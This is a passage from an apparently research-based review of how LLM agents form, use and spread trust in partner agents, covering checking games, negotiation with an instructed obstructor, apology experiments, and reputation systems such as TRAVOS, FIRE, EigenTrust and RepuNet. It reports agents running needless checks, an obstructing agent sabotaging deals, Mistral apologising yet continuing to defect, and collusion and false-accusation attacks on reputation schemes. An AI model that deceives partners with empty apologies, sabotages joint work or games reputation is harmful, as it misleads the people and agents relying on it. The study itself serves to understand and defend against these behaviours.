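The models differ in whether recent or early errors make them more suspicious. In games 9 to 11, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after errors in games 4 and 5, and 82% after errors in games 1 and 2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 43% and 21%. Both models were more suspicious after the more recent errors, as they should be according to the calculation. Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after the recent errors and 55% after the early ones. That looks like a lasting first impression, although the share can stay high even when an agent makes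 very few checks.

A simpler explanation is that the agents missed some of the errors. After an error in game 1, they are likely to watch D in game 2 and catch a second error. By game 5 they may have stopped checking, and then the only sign of a wrong answer is a dead volunteer. If the script contains two scattered errors, the agents could therefore notice only one and a half on average. Telling them after every game whether D was right would show whether the order of the errors matters in itself.

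### Why the most cautious model scored worst

GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition, from 3.80 coins per game when D was reliable to 2.60 when D was wrong in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest in every condition and never averaged more than 1.17. Across the conditions with errors, Flash checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. 99% of the Flash agents that died did so because nobody had volunteered.

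The rules of the game explain much of this. An agent cannot check and volunteer in the same round. If all four teammates check, no one can volunteer, and each has a 25% chance of being eliminated. So checking can cost an agent one coin and also put the rest at risk. The same penalty caused at least 68% of eliminations for every model.

It is unclear from the scores whether gaining trust helped. GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed its behaviour, yet with a reliable D it scored 3.44, more than Opus or Sonnet, because it had never checked much. Gemini 3.1 Pro formed strong trust and scored 3.79 with a reliable D, but its score fell below 2 when D was wrong in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. Chen concludes that no single trust policy is best. A cautious model might well do better in the code-repairing team, where an undetected failure creates 12 times as much work as a check and a short delay is not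 fatal.

### Reacting to evidence and reacting by the right amount

Chen's game has no calculated best policy, so it can show that a model changes its checking but not whether the change is correct. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios for which they could calculate the best decision exactly. Each scenario has three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The instructions state every probability and cost the model needs.

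In one scenario, a partner does a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. It has a 70% chance of being good at each type, independently. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it is bad at. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to a coin toss. Failure on the last job loses 12 units, while using a guaranteed backup loses 3.5.

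If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the software change then lowers it to 72.5%. Delegating the last job has an expected loss of 3.18, so the backup is not worth buying. If the first job fails, the chance drops to 25%, and the software change then raises it to 35%. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 5.88, so the backup is the better choice. The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision, because it gives no information about the partner's ability at X.

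A model can respond to such evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. Chu and Huang tested this with 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done or in the rules behind it. The best decision differed between the two histories in 31 of the pairs. In one pair, the best choice is to keep an ordinary contract after a partner's success and switch to one that pays for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one, with a guaranteed result, after the failure. They were right to become more cautious after the failure, but they chose too much protection in both cases.

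If the best policy is to check nothing after a success and only the list of deleted files after a failure, the debugging agent would make the same mistake by checking the list after every success and searching the whole repository after every failure. Chen's measure would correctly show that the agent's trust had fallen, but not that the agent checks too much after both successes and failures.

| Model | All three decisions right | Right direction (of 36 pairs) | Both decisions right (of 36 pairs) | Needless tests (of 32 chances) |
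|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 |

The last column comes from scenarios in which a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was not worth its cost in 32 of these scenarios, but six of the seven models often tested anyway. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no possible benefit, because nothing they could reveal about the partner would have changed what the model should do next.

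The same models sometimes passed up information that was worth having. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher expected cost on the first job but showed how good a partner was. For example, an agent planning a route can reserve the routes of two advisers or rely on one. For the first job, the expected cost is 1.837 with both and 1.860 with one, but an agent that reserves both learns only that at least one adviser worked. Over all three jobs, the cost is 8.68 if the agent starts with one adviser and 9.28 if it starts with both. Sonnet 5 chose the first move with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku 4.5 did so in all of them.

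Seven of these tasks also came in a version where the model could buy the same information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet 5 bought it all seven times. It paid to learn about a partner when the option looked like a check, but overlooked the chance to learn from ordinary work. An observer that behaves this way would spend heavily on inspections while dividing up the work in ways that hide which partners are reliable.

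Poor estimates of the partner explain only part of the models' mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each possible partner type. Haiku 4.5 then changed six decisions from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, while Luna corrected four and got three newly wrong. The researchers ran each scenario only once per model, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

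The benchmark also tests mental arithmetic, because the models had no calculator and a program could solve every scenario from the stated numbers. Qwen and DeepSeek lost further marks because an unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as an error. Many mistakes were also small. Even the highest average excess cost, Haiku 4.5's, was only 8% of the gap between the best and worst available choices.

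### Trust scores that agents do not use

An observer can also hold accurate trust scores and fail to act on them. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using a negotiation framework called TASMAN. Five agents, playing organisations such as a delivery company and a city transport department, must settle five issues with four options each. They have up to 15 rounds, and a proposal passes if four of the five accept it. Each agent has private preferences and a minimum it should accept. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail, but there is always a deal that suits the other four, and they can pass it without the obstructor's vote.

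The same agents negotiated 20 times, over a new set of terms each time, and the researchers repeated the whole sequence ten times. The agents carried nothing from one negotiation to the next except their trust scores for one another. They formed the scores in one of three ways:

- In the Beta version, the model counts each party's good and bad acts, and a program applies the Beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
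- In the rubric version, the model works out five set measures, such as how often a party's refusal sank a proposal that was one vote short.
- In the free-form version, the model chooses its own criteria.

All three methods identified the obstructor quickly. By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave it their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with 25% expected from random scoring. These figures are for Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash in the main setting, where the honest agents were two hard bargainers and two more flexible agents.

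The obstructor had the lowest trust score, but how low depended on the scoring method. When Gemini chose its own criteria, its trust in the obstructor fell to about 0.2 by the last negotiation. Under the Beta version, the obstructor's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 on average, close to the starting value of 0.5, while scores for honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A system that isolated agents with a Beta score below 0.3 would have left the obstructor in place. Its Beta score stayed near 0.5 partly because the instructions did not count refusing a deal as a bad act in itself, since honest hard bargainers also refuse deals. Sarker and colleagues found that the agents reported far more good acts by honest parties than bad acts by the obstructor.

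When Grok chose its own criteria and had no advice on using the scores, it raised its trust in everyone, including the obstructor, which ended at 0.62. With advice, Grok agents playing hard bargainers still trusted the obstructor at 0.56 on average, while flexible agents averaged 0.31. In their private notes, the hard bargainers often treated the obstructor's steady refusal of every deal as a sign of predictability and counted it in the obstructor's favour.

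The next table shows how often talks ended in a deal in a second setting, which had one hard bargainer and three flexible agents. "Advice" means the agents also had instructions on how to use the scores when they proposed and voted.

| Trust information | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Free-form scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Free-form scores and advice | 68.5% | 52.5% |
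| Beta scores | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| Beta scores and advice | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Random scores and advice | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone and advice | 49.0% | 31.0% |

Scores with advice raised Grok's rate by 23 percentage points, the largest gain in the study. Scores without advice did not raise Grok's rate, and they gave neither model a statistically clear improvement in any condition. But Gemini gained 12 points from free-form scores alone and 16 with advice, so the advice mattered less for Gemini. The 23 points also include some effect of the advice itself. With random scores, Grok's rate was 10 points above its baseline, though that difference could be chance. In the setting with two hard bargainers, Grok's best gain was 12 points and Gemini showed no clear change.

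The researchers tested whether advice improved the scores or how agents used them. They took the scores that Grok had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had received advice. In the second setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the scores formed without advice were already good enough.

A proposal can pass with one refusal but not two. If the obstructor always refuses, a refusal from any honest agent blocks the deal, so an agent that knows who the obstructor is should treat its own vote as decisive. In about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust scores in the main setting, at least one deal that suited all the honest parties failed because one hard bargainer refused it along with the obstructor. Those hard bargainers had usually identified the obstructor, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that their own vote was decisive. With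 advice, Grok's hard bargainers settled more often with agents they trusted, while Gemini's mostly disregarded the scores.

The result applies to models that bargain too hard. Sarker and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, which reached a deal in more than 94% of negotiations without trust scores, so adding the scores could produce few extra deals.

### Stated trust and acted trust

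*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, tested whether experimenters can measure trust between agents simply by asking them about it. The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust between two copies of a model. Some used small talk or a prewritten friendly conversation, and others told the model that its partner was, for instance, a long-time collaborator. They then measured trust in three ways: the model's answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, the share of a budget it invested with its partner, and how often it changed its answer to a disputed question after the partner argued against it.

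The methods that most raised the trust agents stated were not the ones that most raised the trust they showed in their behaviour. Of the 15 correlations between a part of the questionnaire and a measure of behaviour, 14 were negative. The strongest was −0.54, between stated faith in the partner and investment from a budget of $1,000. With only 24 methods to compare, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 could easily be chance, and only two of the 15 were stronger than that. The safer conclusion is that stated trust did not predict behaviour overall, and that at medium stakes higher stated trust went with less trusting behaviour.

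These correlations compare methods of building trust, so they do not show that a model which claims more trust invests less. On average, most of the methods raised both stated trust and how easily models were persuaded. The measures of behaviour also disagreed with one another, as methods that made models easier to persuade tended to make them invest slightly less. A model's willingness to invest is therefore a poor guide to whether it will believe its partner, and experimenters have to measure the kind of reliance that matters for the job.

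Small talk raised the persuasion rate on disputed questions by 15 to 18 percentage points in all eight versions the researchers tried, although the arguments were word for word the same. This should worry anyone running a team of agents, because trust rose while the partner's reliability stayed the same. Three rounds of chat about hobbies contain no evidence that a partner is right about anything else.

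A partner's words can also mislead the observer. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told the agents the result of the last round, let each one apologise, and then had both choose their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it and then kept defecting, even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated.

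In a second experiment, an agent could back its apology by taking on part of the other's penalty. After one player had exploited the other, mutual cooperation followed such offers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those from Claude and Mistral. So even an apology backed this way predicts the next move better for some models than for others. The agents had little reason to follow through, because the experiment ended with the next move and they had no future relationship to protect. Still, if the cleanup agent apologises for deleting a test, the debugging agent should wait until the cleanup agent's next few jobs have been checked before raising its trust.

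### Why the results do not add up to one picture

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut its checking by more than half in Chen's game, while Sonnet 5 bought needless tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios. These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Chen compared Sonnet 4.6 with a version of itself that started from more than five checks a game, so it could still have been checking too much after the cut. Chu and Huang compared Sonnet 5 with a calculated best decision. Chen's agents had to discover how reliable D was, as agents at work must, but nobody knows exactly how much they should have checked. Chu and Huang's scenarios have a known best decision, but the instructions supply the error rates that an observer would normally have to estimate.

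The agents' memories also differed. Chen's agents wrote their own summaries, Sarker and colleagues' agents kept only a number for each partner, and Chu and Huang's agents saw the complete history. This could affect how long suspicion lasts. A summary may keep the judgement that D is unreliable long after it has dropped the errors behind that judgement, while a score with a forgetting factor fades at a set rate. If so, Chen's results on recovery may depend as much on the memory as on the model, and changing the memory would be an easy way to change how an agent trusts.

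The partners in these experiments were not much like colleagues. Chen's D followed a script regardless of what the others did, and Chu and Huang's partners were sets of probabilities. The obstructor in TASMAN could adapt, but it was instructed to obstruct. In most of the experiments the agents were copies of one model, so a result may depend on how that model behaves as a partner. Sarker and colleagues compared single-model groups with mixed groups. Across both kinds of group, honest agents using free-form scores and advice identified a Gemini obstructor in at least 96.6% of assessments, but a Grok obstructor in as few as 89.2%.

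Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are several generations old, and most of the models in Chen's game already have successors in Chu and Huang's tests. The near-perfect score of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that needless checking is not a fixed trait of language models, but Sol might not manage its trust as well if it had to learn the error rates itself.

The experiments were also short. The longest ran for 20 negotiations, Chen's sequences with errors ran for 11 games, and Chu and Huang's scenarios ran for three decisions. The debugging agent may work with the same partner for thousands of jobs, and no one has yet measured how a language model's trust changes over that many jobs.

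## How a change of trust spreads to other agents

Most of the agents in these experiments judged their partners from their own dealings with them. In a team that shares information, an agent can also lose trust in a partner that has never failed it. Suppose the patching agent discovers that the cleanup agent has deleted a test the team needs. Its loss of trust can reach other agents by three routes:

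- The patching agent reports the failure to the debugging agent, which lowers its own trust in the cleanup agent.
- An agent that knows neither of them depends on a chain of acquaintances, each trusting the next, and the opinion at the far end of the chain has just become worse.
- An observer becomes suspicious of agents that run on the same model as the cleanup agent or worked on the same job.

### What a report is worth

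The simplest way to use a report is to add the reporter's successes and failures to the observer's own and apply the Beta rule to the total. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, point out that this gives the same score as if the observer had seen every outcome itself, but only if the partner treats everyone alike and the reporter tells the truth and judges success by the same standard as the observer. They expected these conditions to fail often, so their model, TRAVOS, discounts each report according to how accurate the reporter has been in the past.

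TRAVOS sorts reported trust scores into bands, such as 0.8 to 1. If the patching agent gives the cleanup agent a score in that band, the debugging agent looks at other partners that the patching agent scored similarly and counts how often its own dealings with them succeeded. From this count it calculates the probability that such partners really succeed 80% to 100% of the time, and it uses that probability as the patching agent's accuracy. With no history, the accuracy starts at 0.2, because the band covers a fifth of the scale. After six dealings that all succeeded, it is 0.79.

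The observer then moves the report towards 0.5, the score of a complete stranger:

discounted score = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported score − 0.5)

A matching formula makes the report less certain, and the observer converts the result back into successes and failures.

| Reporter's accuracy | A report of 20 successes counts as | A report of 200 successes counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 successes | 200 successes |
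| 0.8 | 10.0 successes, 0.7 failures | 20.0 successes, 1.4 failures |
| 0.2 | 0.9 successes, 0.3 failures | 1.1 successes, 0.4 failures |

Exaggeration gains a reporter little. At an accuracy of 0.8, no claim, however large, counts for more than about 22 successes.

Suppose the debugging agent has seen the cleanup agent do four jobs, all successfully, which gives a trust score of 0.833. The patching agent then reports 20 more successes. At full weight, the report would raise the score to 0.962, high enough for the debugging agent to stop checking at the costs used so far. If the report is weighted for an accuracy of 0.8, the score rises only to 0.896, so the debugging agent keeps checking.

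If the same report comes from a stranger, the score falls to 0.818. The stranger's praise lowers trust here because the formula turns it into a score of 0.59, which is below the observer's own estimate. In TRAVOS, the observer seeks reports only when its own record is too short for a confident estimate, which limits this effect.

Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market with 20 reporters and service providers of every level of reliability. Reports were helpful overall even when half the reporters lied as much as they could. If the observer had dealt with each reporter only ten times, however, the lies could temporarily make its estimates worse than its own experience alone. When all 20 lied, an observer that relied on them did worse than one that gave every provider 0.5. (An observer could do better by reversing the reports of a consistent liar, but TRAVOS only discounts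 them.)

TRAVOS also assumes that partners do not change, so a real decline in one agent can reduce trust in an honest agent that vouched for it. If the patching agent truthfully praises the cleanup agent, which then degrades, the debugging agent sees failures where the report led it to expect successes. It therefore also lowers its estimate of the patching agent's accuracy. Knowing the date of each report would help the debugging agent avoid this mistake.

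### Reports beside direct experience

An observer can also keep its own experience separate from other agents' reports until it combines them in the last step. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) calculates separate ratings from four sources: direct experience, witness reports, references that the partner presents about itself, and rules about roles, such as how far to trust a friend's agent. The partner picks its own references, so they are probably biased in its favour, but even an observer that knows no other agents can use them.

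FIRE's ratings run from −1 to +1, and the overall rating is a weighted average of the ratings from each source. Each source's weight is a coefficient chosen by the designer, multiplied by the source's reliability. Reliability rises with the number of ratings, up to a limit, and is lower when the ratings disagree.

For a worked case, suppose the limit is ten ratings and the designer gives direct experience a coefficient of 2 and witnesses 1. The debugging agent has four good jobs on record, so its own rating is +1 with a reliability of 0.4. Witnesses supply eight good ratings and two bad ones, which average 0.6 with a reliability of 0.68. The overall rating is

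(2 × 0.4 × 1 + 1 × 0.68 × 0.6) ÷ (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.68) = 0.82

That is a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the witnesses' ratings worsen to five good and five bad, the score falls to 0.81. For an observer with ten good jobs of its own, the same news would lower the score only from 0.95 to 0.90. Other agents' changes of trust therefore affect newcomers more than long-standing partners.

In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using SPORAS, an earlier system that treats all ratings alike. Every agent reported honestly, but the quality of a service fell with the distance between provider and customer, so an honest report from a nearby customer could mislead a distant one. This favoured FIRE, which gives extra weight to direct experience. Its advantage should be smaller where a provider serves everyone equally well.

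### Trust along a chain

The debugging agent may not know any agent that has worked with the cleanup agent. In FIRE, it asks its acquaintances for ratings, and those that have none refer it to others that might. The search stops when it has found enough witnesses (agents with ratings to share) or the chain of referrals has reached a set length. Witnesses give their ratings directly to the debugging agent, so the agents that made the referrals can't distort them.

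Agents can also pass on the opinion itself. Suppose the patching agent scores the cleanup agent at 0.95 and tells a release agent, which publishes the team's finished code. The release agent then tells the debugging agent. If each link has an accuracy of 0.8, the discount formula turns 0.95 into 0.86 after the first link and 0.79 after the second. If the patching agent later lowers its score by 0.30, to 0.65, the drop shrinks to 0.24 after the first link and 0.19 after the second.

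Trust should be calculated differently for a chain of work than for a chain of reports. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* gives the example of three agents that hand a task down a chain and are each right 85% of the time. The final answer is correct only about 61% of the time, because every agent has to be right. In a chain of reports, an unreliable messenger is no evidence that the partner is bad, so it should move the observer's score for the partner towards 0.5. If the observer instead multiplied trust along the chain, as it would for a chain of work, a partner scored at 0.95 would end up at 0.25 after six links. That is low enough for the partner to be isolated just because it is far from the observer.

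### EigenTrust

EigenTrust combines all such chains into one score for each agent. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks in which some members handed out fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

1. Each agent subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with every other agent from its satisfactory ones. It replaces a negative result with zero.
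2. It divides these numbers by their sum, so that it hands out exactly 1 unit of trust in total. Without this step, a dishonest agent could swing the result by giving its friends enormous ratings.
3. The system gives every agent the same starting score. Each agent then distributes its score among the others according to its split, and what an agent receives becomes its new score.
4. The system repeats the distribution until the scores stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

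An agent's opinion thus carries weight in proportion to its own score, which depends on the opinions of others, and so on along every chain. (In mathematical terms, the final scores are the principal eigenvector of the table of splits, which gives the method its name.)

Three agents, A, B and C, each divide their trust equally between the other two, so each scores 1/3. C then deviates slightly in a job for A, and A changes its split to 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. B and C keep their equal splits.

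| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.258 |
| Final | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |

C loses 0.10 in the first round but then recovers a third of that loss, because B gives half of its larger score to C. B gains 0.07 without doing anything. If B then makes the same shift, giving 0.8 to A and 0.2 to C, C's score falls to 0.17, while A and B have 0.42 each.

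A reacts strongly to a small deviation. If A had recorded four satisfactory jobs with each partner, it would reach a split of 0.8 to 0.2 by counting C's one failure three times. If it counted the failure only once, the split would be 0.57 to 0.43, and C would fall only to 0.32.

B's gain shows that these scores are shares of a fixed total, not chances of success. If all three agents became equally unreliable, each would still score 1/3, as long as each still had some satisfactory balance to divide. An isolation threshold of 0.3 would cut off C in the example, and in a healthy team of four it would cut off everyone, since each member would score 0.25. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps make a partner with a bad record look the same as one the agent has never dealt with.

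When members always choose the partner with the highest score, who ranks highest can depend on luck. In a simulation with 20 well-behaved members, a different member became the source of most downloads in each run. Choosing partners at random in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance reserved for those with a score of zero, reduced the busiest member's share to 8% of requests.

### Agents trusted from the start

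The three-agent example leaves out a part of EigenTrust that its designers call essential. In every round, the system gives a fixed share of all trust to a few pre-trusted agents, such as the first members of a network. Suppose this share is 20% and A is the only pre-trusted agent. With equal splits, A then scores 0.43 and the others 0.29 each. C loses 26% of its score if A makes its shift away from C, but only 17% if B makes the same shift instead. A change of trust by a pre-trusted agent therefore affects the others more.

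Pre-trusted agents serve mainly to break up groups that praise one another. If B and C gave all their trust to each other, the plain version would leave them with 0.5 each and A with nothing. If A is pre-trusted, it keeps 0.2 even while it still trusts B and C. Once A withdraws that trust, B and C both drop to zero, because new trust enters only through A.

This protection depends on choosing the right agents. If A were part of the dishonest group, the group would have a permanent source of trust. An operator who builds a team can choose a well-tested agent for the role, but in an open registry somebody has to decide whom everyone else should trust from the start.

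*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that a language-model agent inherit some reputation from trusted agents that vouch for it. The proposal is conceptual and includes no new measurements.

### One failure, counted twice

An observer that adds up reports can count one event more than once. Suppose the debugging agent has seen 20 clean jobs by the cleanup agent, which gives a score of 0.955. The patching agent then sees the cleanup agent fail once and tells both the release agent and a planning agent. Both pass the report to the debugging agent, which records two failures.

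With one failure on record, the debugging agent could stop checking after one more success, but with two failures it needs 12 more successes. The second messenger therefore makes it check 11 more jobs without providing any new evidence about the cleanup agent.

Discounting doesn't solve this problem. If the debugging agent counts each of the two messages as 0.8 of a failure, it still records 1.6 failures for one event. TRAVOS can make the same error, because it adds up reports assuming they are independent. Successes are also double-counted, so 20 successes reported by two messengers become 40.

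Agents can avoid counting a report twice if every report states who observed the outcome and on which job. When the debugging agent receives "patching agent, job 21, failure" a second time, it recognises the entry and does not add it again. The second copy may make the agent more confident that the message is genuine, so it could raise the report's weight from 0.8 towards 1, but never above 1. Ratings in FIRE already name the rater, the partner and the interaction. EigenTrust avoids double counting because each agent submits only opinions based on its own dealings, and the calculation then spreads those opinions to other agents.

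Agents therefore need to exchange outcomes as well as scores. If the release agent merges the failure into its own record and passes on only a score of 0.87, the debugging agent cannot tell which failures produced that number, or whether it has already counted them. Recording the source of each outcome takes more storage and reveals who complained about whom, which may discourage honest criticism.

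Reports with different origins may not be independent evidence, since one broken file server can ruin jobs for several observers. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, language-model agents that share training data and prompts can also make identical mistakes, and then even a large majority vote gives little protection. If three reporters run on one model and all mistake a correct deletion for an error, their reports are worth little more than one. The entry should also record which model made the judgement.

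### False praise and false accusations

A dishonest reporter can praise a bad partner or accuse a good one. TRAVOS limits both by comparing a reporter's claims with later experience, separately for each band of scores. A reporter whose praise has always been accurate still starts at 0.2 when it first gives somebody a very low score. If such a reporter accuses the cleanup agent of 200 failures, they count as 1.1. The debugging agent's score would fall from 0.955 to 0.91, and two successful checks would restore reliance.

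False accusations are harder to correct than false praise. An observer that believes false praise soon works with the bad partner and learns that the report was wrong. If it believes a false accusation and avoids the partner, it never sees the results that would prove the accusation false. Giving accused partners a few low-risk jobs and checking the results solves this problem and does little harm if the accusation was true.

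EigenTrust limits accusations more strictly, because no agent can give another a trust score below zero. An accuser can withdraw only its own trust, which has little effect if its own score is low. But the method assumes that agents that do good work also give honest opinions. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this assumption. One group supplies only genuine files, then uses the reputation it gains to vouch for a second group that supplies only fakes. TRAVOS assesses the accuracy of an agent's reports separately from the reliability of its work, so good work alone would not make the first group's praise credible.

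Some systems instead discard reports that differ greatly from the rest. This works if most reporters are honest, but Teacy and colleagues note that when no honest agent has dealt with a partner, the only reports may come from agents with a reason to lie. One attacker can also create many reporters. EigenTrust has several members calculate each score and settles disagreements by vote, so a group that makes up more than 40% of the network can influence the results. Charging for entry raises the cost of assembling such a group, though an attacker with enough to gain can still pay.

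### Suspicion of similar agents and co-workers

Suspicion can also spread without any message. Suppose six cleanup agents run on the same model, and one of them makes four errors in a row. As before, sound agents err on 2% of jobs and degraded ones on 10%. The debugging agent initially gave a 0.5% chance each to a bad update that affects all six and to a fault in this agent alone. After the four errors, each explanation has a 43% chance.

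The chance that any of the other five has degraded therefore rises from 1% to about 43%, although none of them has failed. This increase is sensible, but it should not last if they keep working well. If the debugging agent checks ten jobs by each of the five and finds no errors, the chance of a bad update falls back to about 1%. An observer that lowers its trust in every similar agent, without checking for a shared cause, would keep distrusting five agents that work well.

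Agents that worked on the same job raise a different question, which is who caused the failure. Suppose the patching and cleanup agents each err on 2% of jobs, and their joint work fails. Each has about a 50% chance of being at fault. Recording a full failure against both would count one event twice, so the debugging agent should add half a failure to each record until it knows more. If the cleanup agent's error rate were 10%, its chance of being at fault would be 85% and the patching agent's 17%. (The sum exceeds 100% because both may have erred.)

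This kind of doubt may also be why the Claude models in *Trust Between AI Agents* checked the whole team after D failed once. Records of who did which part of a job help to settle such doubt.

### Gossip among language-model agents

The models described so far fix in advance how an agent uses a report. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, left this to the language models. In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short description of every partner it meets and adds a score from −1 to +1. It may then gossip about the partner to a third agent, which revises its own description and can cut its link to the partner. Each agent also keeps a description of how it thinks others see it. There is no shared score, so two agents can keep disagreeing about the same partner.

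The experiments used 20 agents running GPT-4o-mini, some instructed to favour the group and others themselves. They met in pairs in three settings:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 5 and left the cooperator with nothing.
- In an energy-saving programme, agents decided whether to accept some inconvenience for the common good.
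- In an investment game, one agent handed over money, which doubled, and the other could share it as agreed or keep more.

The researchers ran each setting five times and removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
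| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from agents keeping records of the partners they had met. Adding gossip to those records raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points, which is about as much as the results varied between runs. Gossip without stored reputations gave erratic results, especially in the investment game, where the 26% came with a spread of 34 points. (The paper's text puts cooperation below 20% for both versions without reputations, but its own figures support this only for the version with neither.)

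The comparison does not show why reputation worked, because removing it took away the agents' records of their partners, their descriptions of themselves and the instructions to think about reputation all at once. Sarker and colleagues gave some of their negotiating agents random trust scores to separate the effect of the information from that of the instructions. Testing RepuNet with random reputations would similarly show whether reputations have to be accurate to work. The experiment also measured cooperation rather than how well an agent's reputation matched its behaviour after a small deviation.

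Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive, and they conclude that language models prefer to share good news. But 85% of the agents were taking part by the end, so accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive. A fairer test would compare how often agents pass on the failures and the successes they have seen. If agents do hold back criticism, gossip would spread a rise in trust faster than a fall, and the debugging agent might be among the last to hear about the deleted test.

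## Whether small disturbances fade or grow

When the debugging agent learns about the deleted test, it lowers its trust in the cleanup agent and starts to check its work. The debugging agent now delays jobs it used to accept at once, and the cleanup agent may lower its own trust in return. A team is stable if trust and cooperation return to their earlier levels after one isolated error.

### Two agents that react to each other

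The simplest model has two agents and tracks how far each one's trust in the other has fallen below its usual level. Each round, an agent's loss of trust becomes

next loss = a × own loss + b × partner's loss

Here a is the share of an agent's loss that carries over from the last round, and b is how strongly the agent reacts to its partner's distrust. If both agents have lost the same amount, each round multiplies that amount by a + b. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, a shared loss shrinks by 10% a round and halves in about seven rounds. If b is 0.4 instead, the loss grows by 10% a round.

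The table starts with an error that lowers the debugging agent's trust by 0.10 and leaves the cleanup agent's trust unchanged.

| Round | Debugging agent's loss (b = 0.2) | Cleanup agent's loss (b = 0.2) | Debugging agent's loss (b = 0.4) | Cleanup agent's loss (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
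| 5 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

In both cases, the debugging agent's trust recovers for the first two rounds. When b = 0.4, an operator who watched only that score would notice the problem late, because it builds up first in the cleanup agent.

The pair is stable if a + b is below 1. If the agents react with different strengths, b becomes the square root of the product of the two strengths, so an agent that reacts weakly can offset one that reacts strongly. If the debugging agent reacts with 0.4, disturbances still fade as long as the cleanup agent reacts with less than 0.225. A larger team is harder to keep stable. Three agents that each react to both of the others with a strength of 0.2 give a total of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so a loss grows among them even though it would fade between any two.

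The model assumes that a and b never change, that agents react in proportion to losses of any size, that each agent can tell how much trust the other has lost, and that no new errors occur. Proportional reactions are the least realistic of these assumptions. If the debugging agent's trust falls from 0.98 to 0.96, it still doesn't check, so the cleanup agent has nothing to react to.

Growth also has to stop somewhere, because a trust score cannot fall below 0. If both agents start at 0.955, the growing loss in the table uses up all their trust after about 31 rounds. They then stay at 0, since the formula keeps demanding a bigger loss than they have left to give. Growth stops much earlier if reactions have a limit. If a partner's distrust can add at most 0.06 to an agent's loss in any round, the loss levels off at 0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.20 and trust settles at 0.755. An unstable pair may therefore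 end up in a permanent but moderate chill. (EigenTrust rules out a shared loss altogether, because it only divides up a fixed total of trust.)

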